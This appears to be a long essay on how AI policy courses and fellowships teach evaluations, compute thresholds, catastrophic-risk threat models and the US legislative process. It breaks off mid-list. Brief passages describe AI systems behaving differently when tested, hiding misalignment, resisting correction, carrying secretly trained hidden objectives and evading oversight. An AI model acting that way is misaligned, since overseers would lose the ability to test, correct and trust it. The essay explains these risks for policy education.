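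Student groups treat evaluations as basic knowledge. At Brown, BAIST covers them before any country's policy, and a spring draft of the AISST syllabus includes half an hour of reading on "model evaluations for extreme risks". The hardest thing to teach is probably how little a reassuring result can prove, because testers may have missed the prompt or tools that would bring out an ability, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, covers the second problem as "evaluation awareness".

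Officials need this knowledge to read system cards, and BlueDot's participants practise reading them in their first unit. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that affect security. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that each company also chooses its own methods, so an official comparing two companies' results first has to check whether the companies ran comparable tests.

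In a Canadian course on AI policy, participants explore a database of benchmark scores and discuss what use the scores are to policymakers, given that laws rarely mention them. One reasonable answer is that a sudden rise in scores on hard problems may be an early sign that a ministry should review rules written for older models. Participants also discuss what Canada can do when most frontier developers are elsewhere. One suggestion is to help develop safeguards built into chips.

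Open-weight models are a good test of whether someone understands what weights are. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. This lets researchers study and adapt the model without asking permission, but a rule that relies on the developer to monitor users or cut off access will not work, so any safety check has to come before release. Neither Harvard nor Berkeley assigns a core reading on open weights in the first week.

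### Training compute and the law: a worked example

Students need some arithmetic to understand California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the legal definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the law is in force and that New York and Illinois have enacted similar ones.

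A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's guess, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on about 9 trillion tokens:

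6 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI gives the same figure, also based on the model's parameters and data. This is less than a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶, so Nemotron is not a frontier model under the state's law, but it exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Nvidia would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 49 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

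Even this rough calculation can expose a mistake in a respectable source. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Nemotron is within a factor of six of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed the 10²⁶ threshold in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. An adviser who repeated the Brookings statement would tell a legislator that the law does not yet cover any developer.

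The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, whereas SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results. It also overestimates compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless the person calculating counts only those parameters. Many companies don't publish the two numbers it uses. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI had to infer training compute from benchmark scores, and it labels the estimate "low-precision".

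Even a correct figure for training compute leaves out the computing power used to run the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 680 billion operations per token for a model of Nemotron's size. If a user lets a model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, the computer does roughly 100 times as much work. The model may then solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, though its training compute has not changed. In MAIA's *Week 1*, students learn about this "inference-time scaling" alongside the older kind, which increases training compute. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training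 and running models, and the legal threshold covers only training.

The threshold also misses gains in efficiency. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 fell below it, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In other cases a high figure exaggerates what a model can do. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. Its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

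Legislators still have a good reason to use compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it begins to train a frontier model.

But the threshold needs regular review. Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and review it every year after that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on the largest models, but it would exempt some at least as capable as those covered in 2025. Staff who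 advise on the threshold need to know what it measures.

### How reading lists go out of date

A syllabus ages in the same way as a threshold. The table shows the core readings for week one in two recent syllabuses.

| Reading | Year | Berkeley, autumn 2025 | Harvard, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown, "But what is a neural network?" | 2017 | First 12.5 minutes | First 12.5 minutes |
| Buchanan, "The AI Triad" | 2020 | 21 minutes | Summary only, 5 minutes |
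| Ngo, "Visualizing the deep learning revolution" | 2023 | 15 minutes | – |
| Henshall, "4 charts that show why AI progress is unlikely to slow down" | 2023 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Sevilla and colleagues, "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" | 2024 | – | Extracts, 20 minutes |

The median age of the readings was three and a half years in both courses. That is not a serious problem for the triad or for the video, since networks still learn by adjusting weights. Henshall's headline has also held up well. Claims about what AI can do, or how soon it will do more, go out of date much faster.

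In the introduction to a 2024 article that Harvard's students read, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that, if developers kept scaling, AI might advance as drastically by the end of the decade as it had between GPT-2, which produced rudimentary text in 2019, and GPT-4 in 2023. That advance has largely happened already, so students who rely on the article's timetable will expect it too late. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described striking advances in mathematics and coding within a single year, and models that had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

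MAIA's further reading for *Week 1* includes a trial by METR, which found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. The study is careful, and students can learn a lot from its method, but it is badly out of date as a description of AI coding in late 2026. People tend to remember a striking percentage longer than its date, so students may take the figure as current.

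Policy readings can quickly go out of date. In summer 2025, AISST still assigned an explainer on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked that January. MAIA's five core governance readings for Week 7 all date from 2023 or 2024, and SB 53 itself is only recommended.

Borrowing another group's reading list makes the delay longer. Berkeley's four items exactly match those in a spring draft from AISST, which seems to be older than Harvard's summer version. The summer version had already replaced one of the four. Student volunteers may not have time to check a borrowed list for outdated readings.

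Some teachers plan to revise their readings as the course runs. An AI governance class at Stanford may change its readings until two weeks before each lecture. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* includes old texts and suggests that readers check which of their predictions came true. This exercise would suit a policy seminar well, because officials constantly have to judge forecasts, and students can now compare a forecast from 2023 with what happened.

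### How much technical knowledge is enough

The people who run and recommend these programmes disagree about how much a policy adviser needs to know about how AI works, and about whom to teach. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the organisation behind the Horizon Fellowship, helped recruit for the think tank CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. Zwetsloot recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was "really risky", and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

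This is one recruiter's experience, but the reasoning probably applies elsewhere. It is easier for an employer to send a lawyer to a course on neural networks than to send an engineer to one on which committee chair to call or when a sound proposal has no chance. Yet Zwetsloot regarded the result as "a real loss" to government, and started the fellowship partly because so few programmes offered such applicants training.

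Supporters of the engineers reply that policy people with a little AI knowledge produce vague policy. *Techies Wanted*, an appeal to people with technical backgrounds, argues that AI policy proposals often lack sufficient detail, and that newcomers can enter many governance careers without knowing much about politics. Daniel Zhang, who manages policy initiatives at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), goes further in the institute's *AI Ethics and Public Service*: "You simply can't invest in or regulate AI without an expert in AI." Zhang adds that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America go into government. Route Fifty's *Hiring the people that will put AI to work* (2020) also recommended that agencies put technical skill first and let recruits learn the agency's mission on the job. But that advice was for teams that build AI systems, where a poorly suited recruit may do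 less political damage than in a legislator's office.

Others argue that most policy jobs don't require an expert. 80,000 Hours wants more technical people in governance, but it tells them that many roles need less technical depth than people assume. It reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, and that explaining a compute threshold clearly to a senator's staff can matter more than being at the frontier of research. It considers political and bureaucratic skills as important as technical ones in policy work.

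British officials have made a similar case about civil servants who use AI rather than regulate it. Claudia Lundie of the Home Office wants training to start with AI literacy rather than "where do we press the button?" (Horton, 2026, *Civil servants need AI confidence not just coding skills say government leaders*).

Fellowships also have to choose which technical knowledge to teach. A standard machine-learning course would show a policy adviser how to train a small model, but not how a large company decides that a model is ready for release, or which engineers could delay the release. A few conversations with people who work at such a company might be more useful.

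The chip rule and the compute threshold suggest that each side is right about a different task. Multiplying three numbers is enough to notice that a claim about SB 53 must be wrong, and a lawyer can learn to do it in an afternoon. Writing a definition of a "high-performance chip" that a manufacturer can't easily design around takes someone who knows which specifications are cheap to change. A generalist who has learned the basics may still not see that the second task is harder, so courses should teach policy people when to call a specialist.

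Programmes select people according to the work they train them for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which trains people to do technical research for governance, expects even applicants from law and political science to have "a clear technical background". GovAI accepts congressional and agency staff who don't yet work on AI, and starts by explaining how developers build general-purpose systems.

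## Teaching how AI could cause a catastrophe

A specialist can tell an official that a model is good at finding flaws in software. The official still needs to know who would exploit that ability, against what, and what would get in their way. A threat model answers those questions, and it comes down to five of them:

1. Who or what acts: a criminal, a government, or an AI system that nobody told to do harm?
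2. What can they do with AI that they could not do, or not as cheaply, without it?
3. By what steps does that ability lead to harm?
4. What already stands in the way?
5. Where could someone add another obstacle, and who has the power to do it?

In a small example, a fraudster clones a chief executive's voice and phones the accounts department to demand an urgent payment. Voice cloning is the new ability, and the bank's limit on transfers is an existing barrier. A rule that staff must call back on a known number would be a cheap new barrier, and it would work even if nobody ever learned to detect fake voices.

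Safety engineers analyse accidents in a similar way, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies their terms to AI. A hazard, such as a model with biological knowledge, leads to an event, such as the release of a pathogen, and then to a consequence, such as mass death. Chin usually treats the capability as the hazard, because the same knowledge is also useful for medical research. Governments and companies can intervene "upstream", by limiting what the model can do, or "downstream", by limiting the damage. Chin avoids the word "threat" because it implies an attacker. Some routes to catastrophe don't involve one, and a student who always looks for an attacker will overlook those routes.

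Courses use threat modelling to help participants turn their worries about AI into plans for action. BlueDot Impact brought seven people to its office for five days to work on threat models and possible projects. They left with a template that starts with a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and ends with a plan for breaking it. By Friday they had written up six problems with proposed solutions, on subjects from data-centre security to crisis simulations.

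### The main routes to catastrophe

Misuse is probably the easiest kind of catastrophe to teach, because someone intends the harm. In the biological version, a small group wants to kill many people but lacks the expertise. A model supplies some of it, the group makes and releases a pathogen, and the outbreak spreads before health services can contain it. BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm* assigns an article with the question "What's the Real Risk?" in its title, which the evidence does not settle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how well those barriers would hold. Testing this directly might break national security law or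 a weapons treaty, so researchers often measure how much models help with harmless tasks instead.

Courses use this threat model to argue for testing before release, filters on what models will answer, and better pandemic preparation. Several developers added such safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

In the second family of scenarios, the AI system itself causes the catastrophe. Developers train a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended, which researchers call misalignment. The system behaves well during testing, gains access to computers and money, and resists correction once people depend on it. At Harvard, AISST assigns Ajeya Cotra's "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", a 20-minute reading. Berkeley's BASIS uses a more technical paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

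According to Chin, the argument rests on the ideas that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal and that power helps with almost any goal. Someone who accepts both will want to act before such a system exists, so this family mostly motivates upstream measures. Examples include a requirement that developers stop when models come close to automating AI research, or a treaty between governments. An open letter calling for such a treaty is a core reading in BlueDot Impact's *Defence in Depth*.

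The third family is war and racing between states. Each government fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead, so each cuts back on testing and sees the other's projects as preparations for attack. A minor crisis then escalates. Chin notes that almost any event could be the trigger, which makes this chain of events hard to stop at one particular step. BlueDot's standard reading is "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes deterrence by sabotage. The policies at issue are deterrence, export controls and agreements that countries can verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, ranks war as the biggest threat in its overview of AI misuse, partly because new technologies have so often been used for destruction in war.

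BlueDot Impact's optional readings include an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that disputes the first step of this threat model. He argues that the story of an "AI race" rests on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling. If he is right, a seminar that teaches future officials to see a race may help cause one, so it's odd that the essay is optional.

The fourth risk is concentration of power. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do enough of their work, a small group may no longer need their consent. BlueDot Impact assigns "AI-Enabled Coups" in its introductory course and tells participants in its governance course to read it if they haven't already. In a variant of this risk, someone tampers with a model by secretly training it to serve hidden objectives. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have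 trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether tampering would work in practice. Some experts expect ordinary security measures to be enough to prevent it. The policy response is to secure the development process and prevent any one person or office from controlling the most capable systems alone.

In the last family, catastrophe builds gradually, without an attacker or a single disastrous event. Companies adopt AI because it is useful, people lose their jobs and with them their bargaining power, and institutions come to depend on systems that few people understand. BlueDot's optional reading on this is "What failure looks like", from 2019. Chin compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, which came after traders had spent years automating the market. Automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values before prices rebounded,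 all in under half an hour.

Upstream measures are hard to defend here because most people want the useful systems. Chin therefore focuses downstream, on how society adopts AI and whether people who lose work can still meet their needs. The evidence on jobs is still early. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment by late 2025, but some signs that demand was falling for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

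The policy responses to these families can conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that measures against terrorists may conflict with measures to stop surveillance from spreading. Among the experts BlueDot Impact interviewed for its new courses, those worried about bad actors favoured central control, while those worried about concentrated power favoured decentralisation.

This is a good reason to teach several families together. BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* outlines an earlier version of the organisation's introductory course. Participants spent an hour and a half mapping and ranking threats, then chose one of four to study: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Someone who chose pandemics might well have finished the course supporting surveillance without studying who could abuse it. BlueDot Impact's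 *AGI Strategy*, a newer outline, has units on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by one that brings the arguments together. It lists no separate unit on infrastructure or gradual disempowerment.

### A worked example: a cyberattack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal group uses AI to break into and shut down the software that a region's hospitals share. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

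The evidence that AI has this capability is also fairly strong. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people.

The group would go from capability to harm in three broad steps: finding a weakness, getting in, and disrupting a service that people depend on. How much harm this does depends on the target, since the same intrusion might stop a shop's sales for a day or leave a hospital without its patients' records in the middle of an operation. The attack becomes a catastrophe only if many hospitals fail together or the failure spreads to other services.

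One important barrier to attacks by AI systems has weakened. In their February report, which used evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. In November 2026, however, Ziosi and colleagues described models that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws. A student who repeats the February claim without checking it will underestimate the threat. Other barriers, such as backups and staff who can work on paper, do not depend on how good the models are.

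Evidence that AI has caused actual harm is weaker than evidence that it is capable of harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a security company's finding that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but judge that AI probably played a secondary part in such trends. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent.

The next step is to look for places to intervene:

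| Measure | Who can take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests and close attackers' accounts | AI developers | Attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines |
| Give trusted defenders the strongest tools first | AI developers, perhaps with government advice | Someone has to decide whom to trust |
| Find and repair flaws sooner | Software makers and hospitals | Hospitals need reliable tools, and AI security tools lack standard quality checks |
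| Require companies to report incidents | Legislators | The report comes after something has gone wrong |
| Keep hospitals running without the software | Hospitals and health ministries | It costs money every year, including years with no attack |

The table omits an obvious proposal, which is for governments to restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security.

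The government may not find out at once about an incident like the one in the hospital story, although it is easy to write the story as if it would. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 suggests this, because perhaps nobody had a legal duty to report it. However good its emergency plans are, an agency can't warn other companies or send help until it hears of an incident.

This makes a reporting law a strong candidate for the policy lever. It would have to define an incident, name who must report it and to which agency, and set a deadline. The duty should cover victims as well as developers, because a developer may not know about an attack carried out with a downloaded model. The law could help other hospitals protect themselves sooner, though it would not prevent the first attack. It would also work whether the attacker was a person or an AI system acting alone, which is useful when experts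 disagree about which to expect.

The agency would need people who can understand the reports, and one of BlueDot's optional readings covers how to bring technical staff into government quickly during a crisis. Another, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil and colleagues, looks for gaps in the American government's preparations for three disasters: loss of control of an AI system, the theft of a model, and the creation of a bioweapon. It then proposes placing auditors inside AI companies and setting up emergency response units.

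Existing barriers also differ between countries. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a microbiologist working in Nigeria objects that discussions of AGI strategy often assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure. Where nobody tests wastewater for pathogens, an outbreak can go unnoticed for longer, so a threat model written for Boston may leave out the most useful intervention in rural Nigeria. The microbiologist's course project was a detection system for such regions.

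### Where present harms fit

The same five questions apply to harms that people already suffer, but programmes disagree about whether those harms belong in the syllabus. Training for Good's (TFG) curriculum for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship lists discriminatory algorithms and recommender systems as short-term risks and AGI safety as a longer-term one. At Stanford, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) has a lecture each on bias, disinformation and privacy.

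The student groups at Harvard and Berkeley instead go straight from the technology to "risks from advanced AI systems". AISST's summer reading from the 2024 edition of the international report covers malicious use, loss of control, jobs and market concentration, but includes no extract specifically on discrimination. When applicants ask whether its governance course is about AI ethics, BlueDot Impact tells them that the course focuses on frontier AI and AGI.

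The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these subjects out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and they expect other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover them. A seminar that switches to the new edition may drop these subjects without meaning to, unless it assigns other reading on them.

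A short course has good reason to specialise, since other university courses teach discrimination law and few teach loss of control. But present harms also give students practice with evidence, because they can compare a threat model for fraud with real cases and find out which step they got wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe scams and fake intimate images as well documented, but say that nobody has systematic figures on how common they are. Seeing how hard it is to measure these harms should make students more careful about harms that haven't happened.

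### How a good story misleads

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose a threat model has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has. The probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% per step, it falls to about 3%. Readers rarely do this multiplication, and a well-told scenario doesn't prompt them to do it.

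Students can also make the opposite mistake of breaking one link in a scenario and deciding that the danger has gone, although other routes may lead to the same harm. If three independent routes each have a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

Chin acknowledges that each of the paper's flowcharts shows only one scenario, without probabilities, and that the one for a sudden AI takeover comes from a work of fiction. Chin adds that people who fear such a takeover seldom describe the physical steps, because they think it would follow by default from building a superintelligent system. They may be right, but their argument gives a policy student few causal steps to examine. The dispute is then about the two ideas behind the argument, and a seminar would do better to discuss those than the drones and pathogens in the story.

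*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, so that the choice doesn't depend on any one of them. Similarly, the forum behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) looked for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whichever danger turns out to be real. The reporting law is arguably one such action.

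BlueDot Impact promises that people who finish AGI Strategy will have "an opinion on which threats matter". Their opinion would be better if they also had to write down a probability for each step and say what evidence would change it. Abungu's seminar at ILINA takes a legal approach, spending a week on how much evidence should justify stricter rules and who should have to provide it. One required paper discusses the pitfalls of "evidence-based AI policy", and another explains safety cases, in which a developer has to argue that its system is safe enough. Under that approach, an official could ask a company why it thinks its system is safe enough without first proving that a catastrophe is coming.

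### Who assigns the other side

The usual dissenting text is "AI as Normal Technology", in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. If they are right, many threat models put too little weight on existing barriers.

Stanford treats the essay most seriously. Persily and colleagues require it for the first lecture, along with "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, and an essay by Helen Toner on unresolved debates. Students must come ready to say what each text claims, whether its arguments are good, and whether some alternative is better. For a later assignment, they choose a risk that matters to policy, criticise the existing tests for it and design a better one. The three readings total 132 pages, however, which a student group that sets no homework couldn't get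 through. Aalborg University also pairs the essay with one by Leopold Aschenbrenner that takes the opposite view, and gives students questions to guide their reading.

In the governance course, BlueDot Impact suggests only the essay's policy section, as optional reading, and that is where Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to agreeing with the course's other authors. The forecast that would challenge the threat models is in the parts that participants can skip. AGI Strategy does have a unit called "Examining the objections", placed after those on threats and strategies. The order matters less than who takes the course. BlueDot advertises it to people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan, so a group of eight may not hear the other view defended unless a reading presents it.

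Abungu asks directly whether people overstate the risks, but the three required readings for that week set out the dangers, and one lists ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. A conversation between Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, another sceptic of AI hype, is only suggested. At Harvard, an earlier version of AISST's week on risks had 52 minutes of core reading, all explaining why advanced AI may be dangerous. The summer version added the more neutral international report, but neither version included a core text arguing against this view.

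Several groups say they want independent thinkers. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants participants to develop their own views "as opposed to deferring to the views of others", and Brown's BAIST hopes to give its students "a critical perspective". Students can't easily learn to think independently if every author they read agrees. A group with only an hour could assign ten pages from each side and have members argue for the side they find less convincing, as BlueDot already does with policy strategies.

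Courses should also cover disagreement about remedies. Abungu's required readings for the week on computing power include Toner's "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse". A student can accept every step of the threat model for misuse and still decide that preventing people from getting the technology is the wrong response.

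## Teaching how laws and regulations are made

A participant who has chosen a policy, such as a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, still needs to know how a government would adopt it. Many seminars spend an evening or two on this, and some don't cover it. Placement fellowships have to teach more of it, because their fellows will soon work for people who write, amend and block laws.

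### The Horizon Fellowship's training

Horizon trains its fellows before they look for a host office. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that the training took roughly ten weeks, part-time and mostly online. Fellows learned how the policy world works, who the players are and how to be effective among them. They also practised writing for policymakers and heard from experienced guest speakers.

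The 2027 cohort's training, from January to March, covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing and policy analysis, according to Binghamton University. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of technology specialists from across the policy world.

A year earlier, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* announcement also listed AI and biosecurity policy debates as part of the training. The 2027 announcement doesn't mention them. Horizon may only have shortened its advertisement, but a shift towards procedure would make sense, because Horizon picks people who already know their technology, and engineers can follow AI policy debates at home more easily than they can learn how a committee works. Zwetsloot also says Horizon does not give fellows policy positions, which is easier to avoid when teaching procedure than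 when teaching policy debates.

Fellows going to agencies, Congress and think tanks all take the same training. This suits people who move from one to another, as some do after a year, but ten part-time weeks is too short to cover the work of all three in depth.

After the training, fellows decide which organisations to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them practise for interviews. Most receive several offers. The training therefore partly prepares fellows for interviews, where a candidate who can explain an office's powers will probably make a better impression. Past fellows have worked at the Department of Commerce and for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both of which would have a say in a law on reporting AI incidents.

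Horizon (2026) also advertises programmes for people at other career stages. Its nine-month online Career Accelerator gives each participant a mentor and includes sessions on working in Congress, think tanks and federal agencies. People who already have government experience can apply to its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

Applicants can find out much less about how other fellowships teach this material. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Policy Fellowships* (2025), a series of audio guides, covers TechCongress and the fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). AAAS sends scientists and engineers to any of the three branches of the federal government for one or two years, while TechCongress fellows spend 10 to 12 months in Congress. About 30 seconds of the half-hour AAAS guide are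 about orientation. The outline of the TechCongress guide has a heading for salary and benefits but none for orientation.

### One bill in the House

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June 2026. The bill is 16 widely spaced pages long, so seminar participants could read all of it in an evening.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report a listed event within seven days of learning of it. The list includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of model weights, and abilities that could materially help someone build a biological weapon. It also includes near misses, in which only luck or an outsider prevented something serious.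 A violation could cost a company up to $2 million, and each further day would count as another violation. Only developers would have to report, so a hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack would not.

New staff should learn to check a press release against the bill's text. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office announced in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about the most serious incidents, "including evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself". Under the bill, the 48-hour limit applies only to an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and self-improvement does not trigger it automatically. The bill also has a 30-day limit, but because of a cross-reference it seems to apply only to follow-up reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about the first report of a less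 urgent incident. This may be a drafting error, which a committee could easily correct if someone noticed it.

After a bill is introduced, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, usually on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian. LegiScan's tracking page *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's bill went to Energy and Commerce. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, went to both that committee and the Science Committee. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Speaker would decide later how long the Science Committee could have it. A second committee brings more expertise, but the bill can also stall there.

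Moran's next problem, which no change to the text could solve, was that he does not sit on any of the committees that handle major AI bills, as Irwin explained in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (2026). He sits on Ways and Means, which deals with tax, on Ethics, and on a select committee on China that has technology staff but cannot send a bill to the floor. He therefore has to persuade the chair of Energy and Commerce, who is free to ignore the bill.

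If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments. On the day Moran introduced his bill, the House Science Committee approved one by committee member Jay Obernolte. Obernolte's bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

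Legislators can also use a markup to respond to events. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a September markup of the bill and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. An aide who had already drafted such language would have been very useful then.

Bills approved in committee often go no further. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* on 20 September 2024, and the Science Committee approved it by voice vote five days later. Legilist (2024) lists no later action before that Congress ended. In June 2026, Ross, a Republican and another Democrat introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a voluntary programme,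 run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for reporting flaws in AI systems. In September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Moran's bill had not got even that far by late August. PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, another tracking page, still listed it as introduced, with no recorded votes. The bill had gained two cosponsors, both Democrats, who signed on within a week of each other in August, after the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Sara Jacobs, later floated a bill with Don Beyer that combines parts of Moran's bill with parts of the Kill Switch Act, which Moran also supports. Moran told Irwin in October that he was looking at the combined bill. He will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

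For each step, a fellow needs to know who can stop a bill and what to find out about them:

| Step | Who can change or stop the bill | What a fellow should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The sponsor, who settles the first text | Who in the other party would cosponsor it |
| Referral | The Speaker, who chooses the committees | Whether different wording would send it to a friendlier committee |
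| Markup | The chair, who decides whether to hold one, and members with amendments | What the chair wants, and which amendments are coming |
| House floor | The majority's leaders, who control the schedule | Whether two-thirds of members would back it, which allows a faster vote |
| Senate | Committee chairs, party leaders, and any 41 senators who refuse to end debate | Whether a senator has a matching bill |
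| President | The president, unless two-thirds of both houses override a veto | Whether the White House has its own plan |

### Attaching a bill to one that must pass

Many bills become law only as part of a larger one. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy, every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it. An opponent of one of these measures has to decide whether blocking it is worth holding up the whole defence bill.

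Three bills on chip exports took this route in 2026. In July, China denounced the move to put them into the defence bill, the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and leaders can add or drop provisions at that stage.

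*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) states that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that one of the bills would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. A student who had learned only the formal steps would probably have watched the Armed Services committees rather than Scott's committee.

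An incident-reporting bill could also be attached to the defence bill, but its supporters would need the agreement of the committee chairs who normally handle the subject and a final text before negotiations closed. Even a good proposal that arrives in January has to wait most of a year for the next defence bill.

### What happens after a law passes

Moran's bill would leave its most important decision, which models to cover, to the Commerce Department. Nobody would have to report anything until Commerce had designated those models. Irwin describes the bill as the only one that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the Hugging Face attack. But even if Congress had enacted it on the day Moran introduced it, Commerce would have had until 22 December to designate the models, so the reporting requirement might not have been in effect when the attack became public in July.

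Federal agencies usually make such rules in four steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and explains its reasons.
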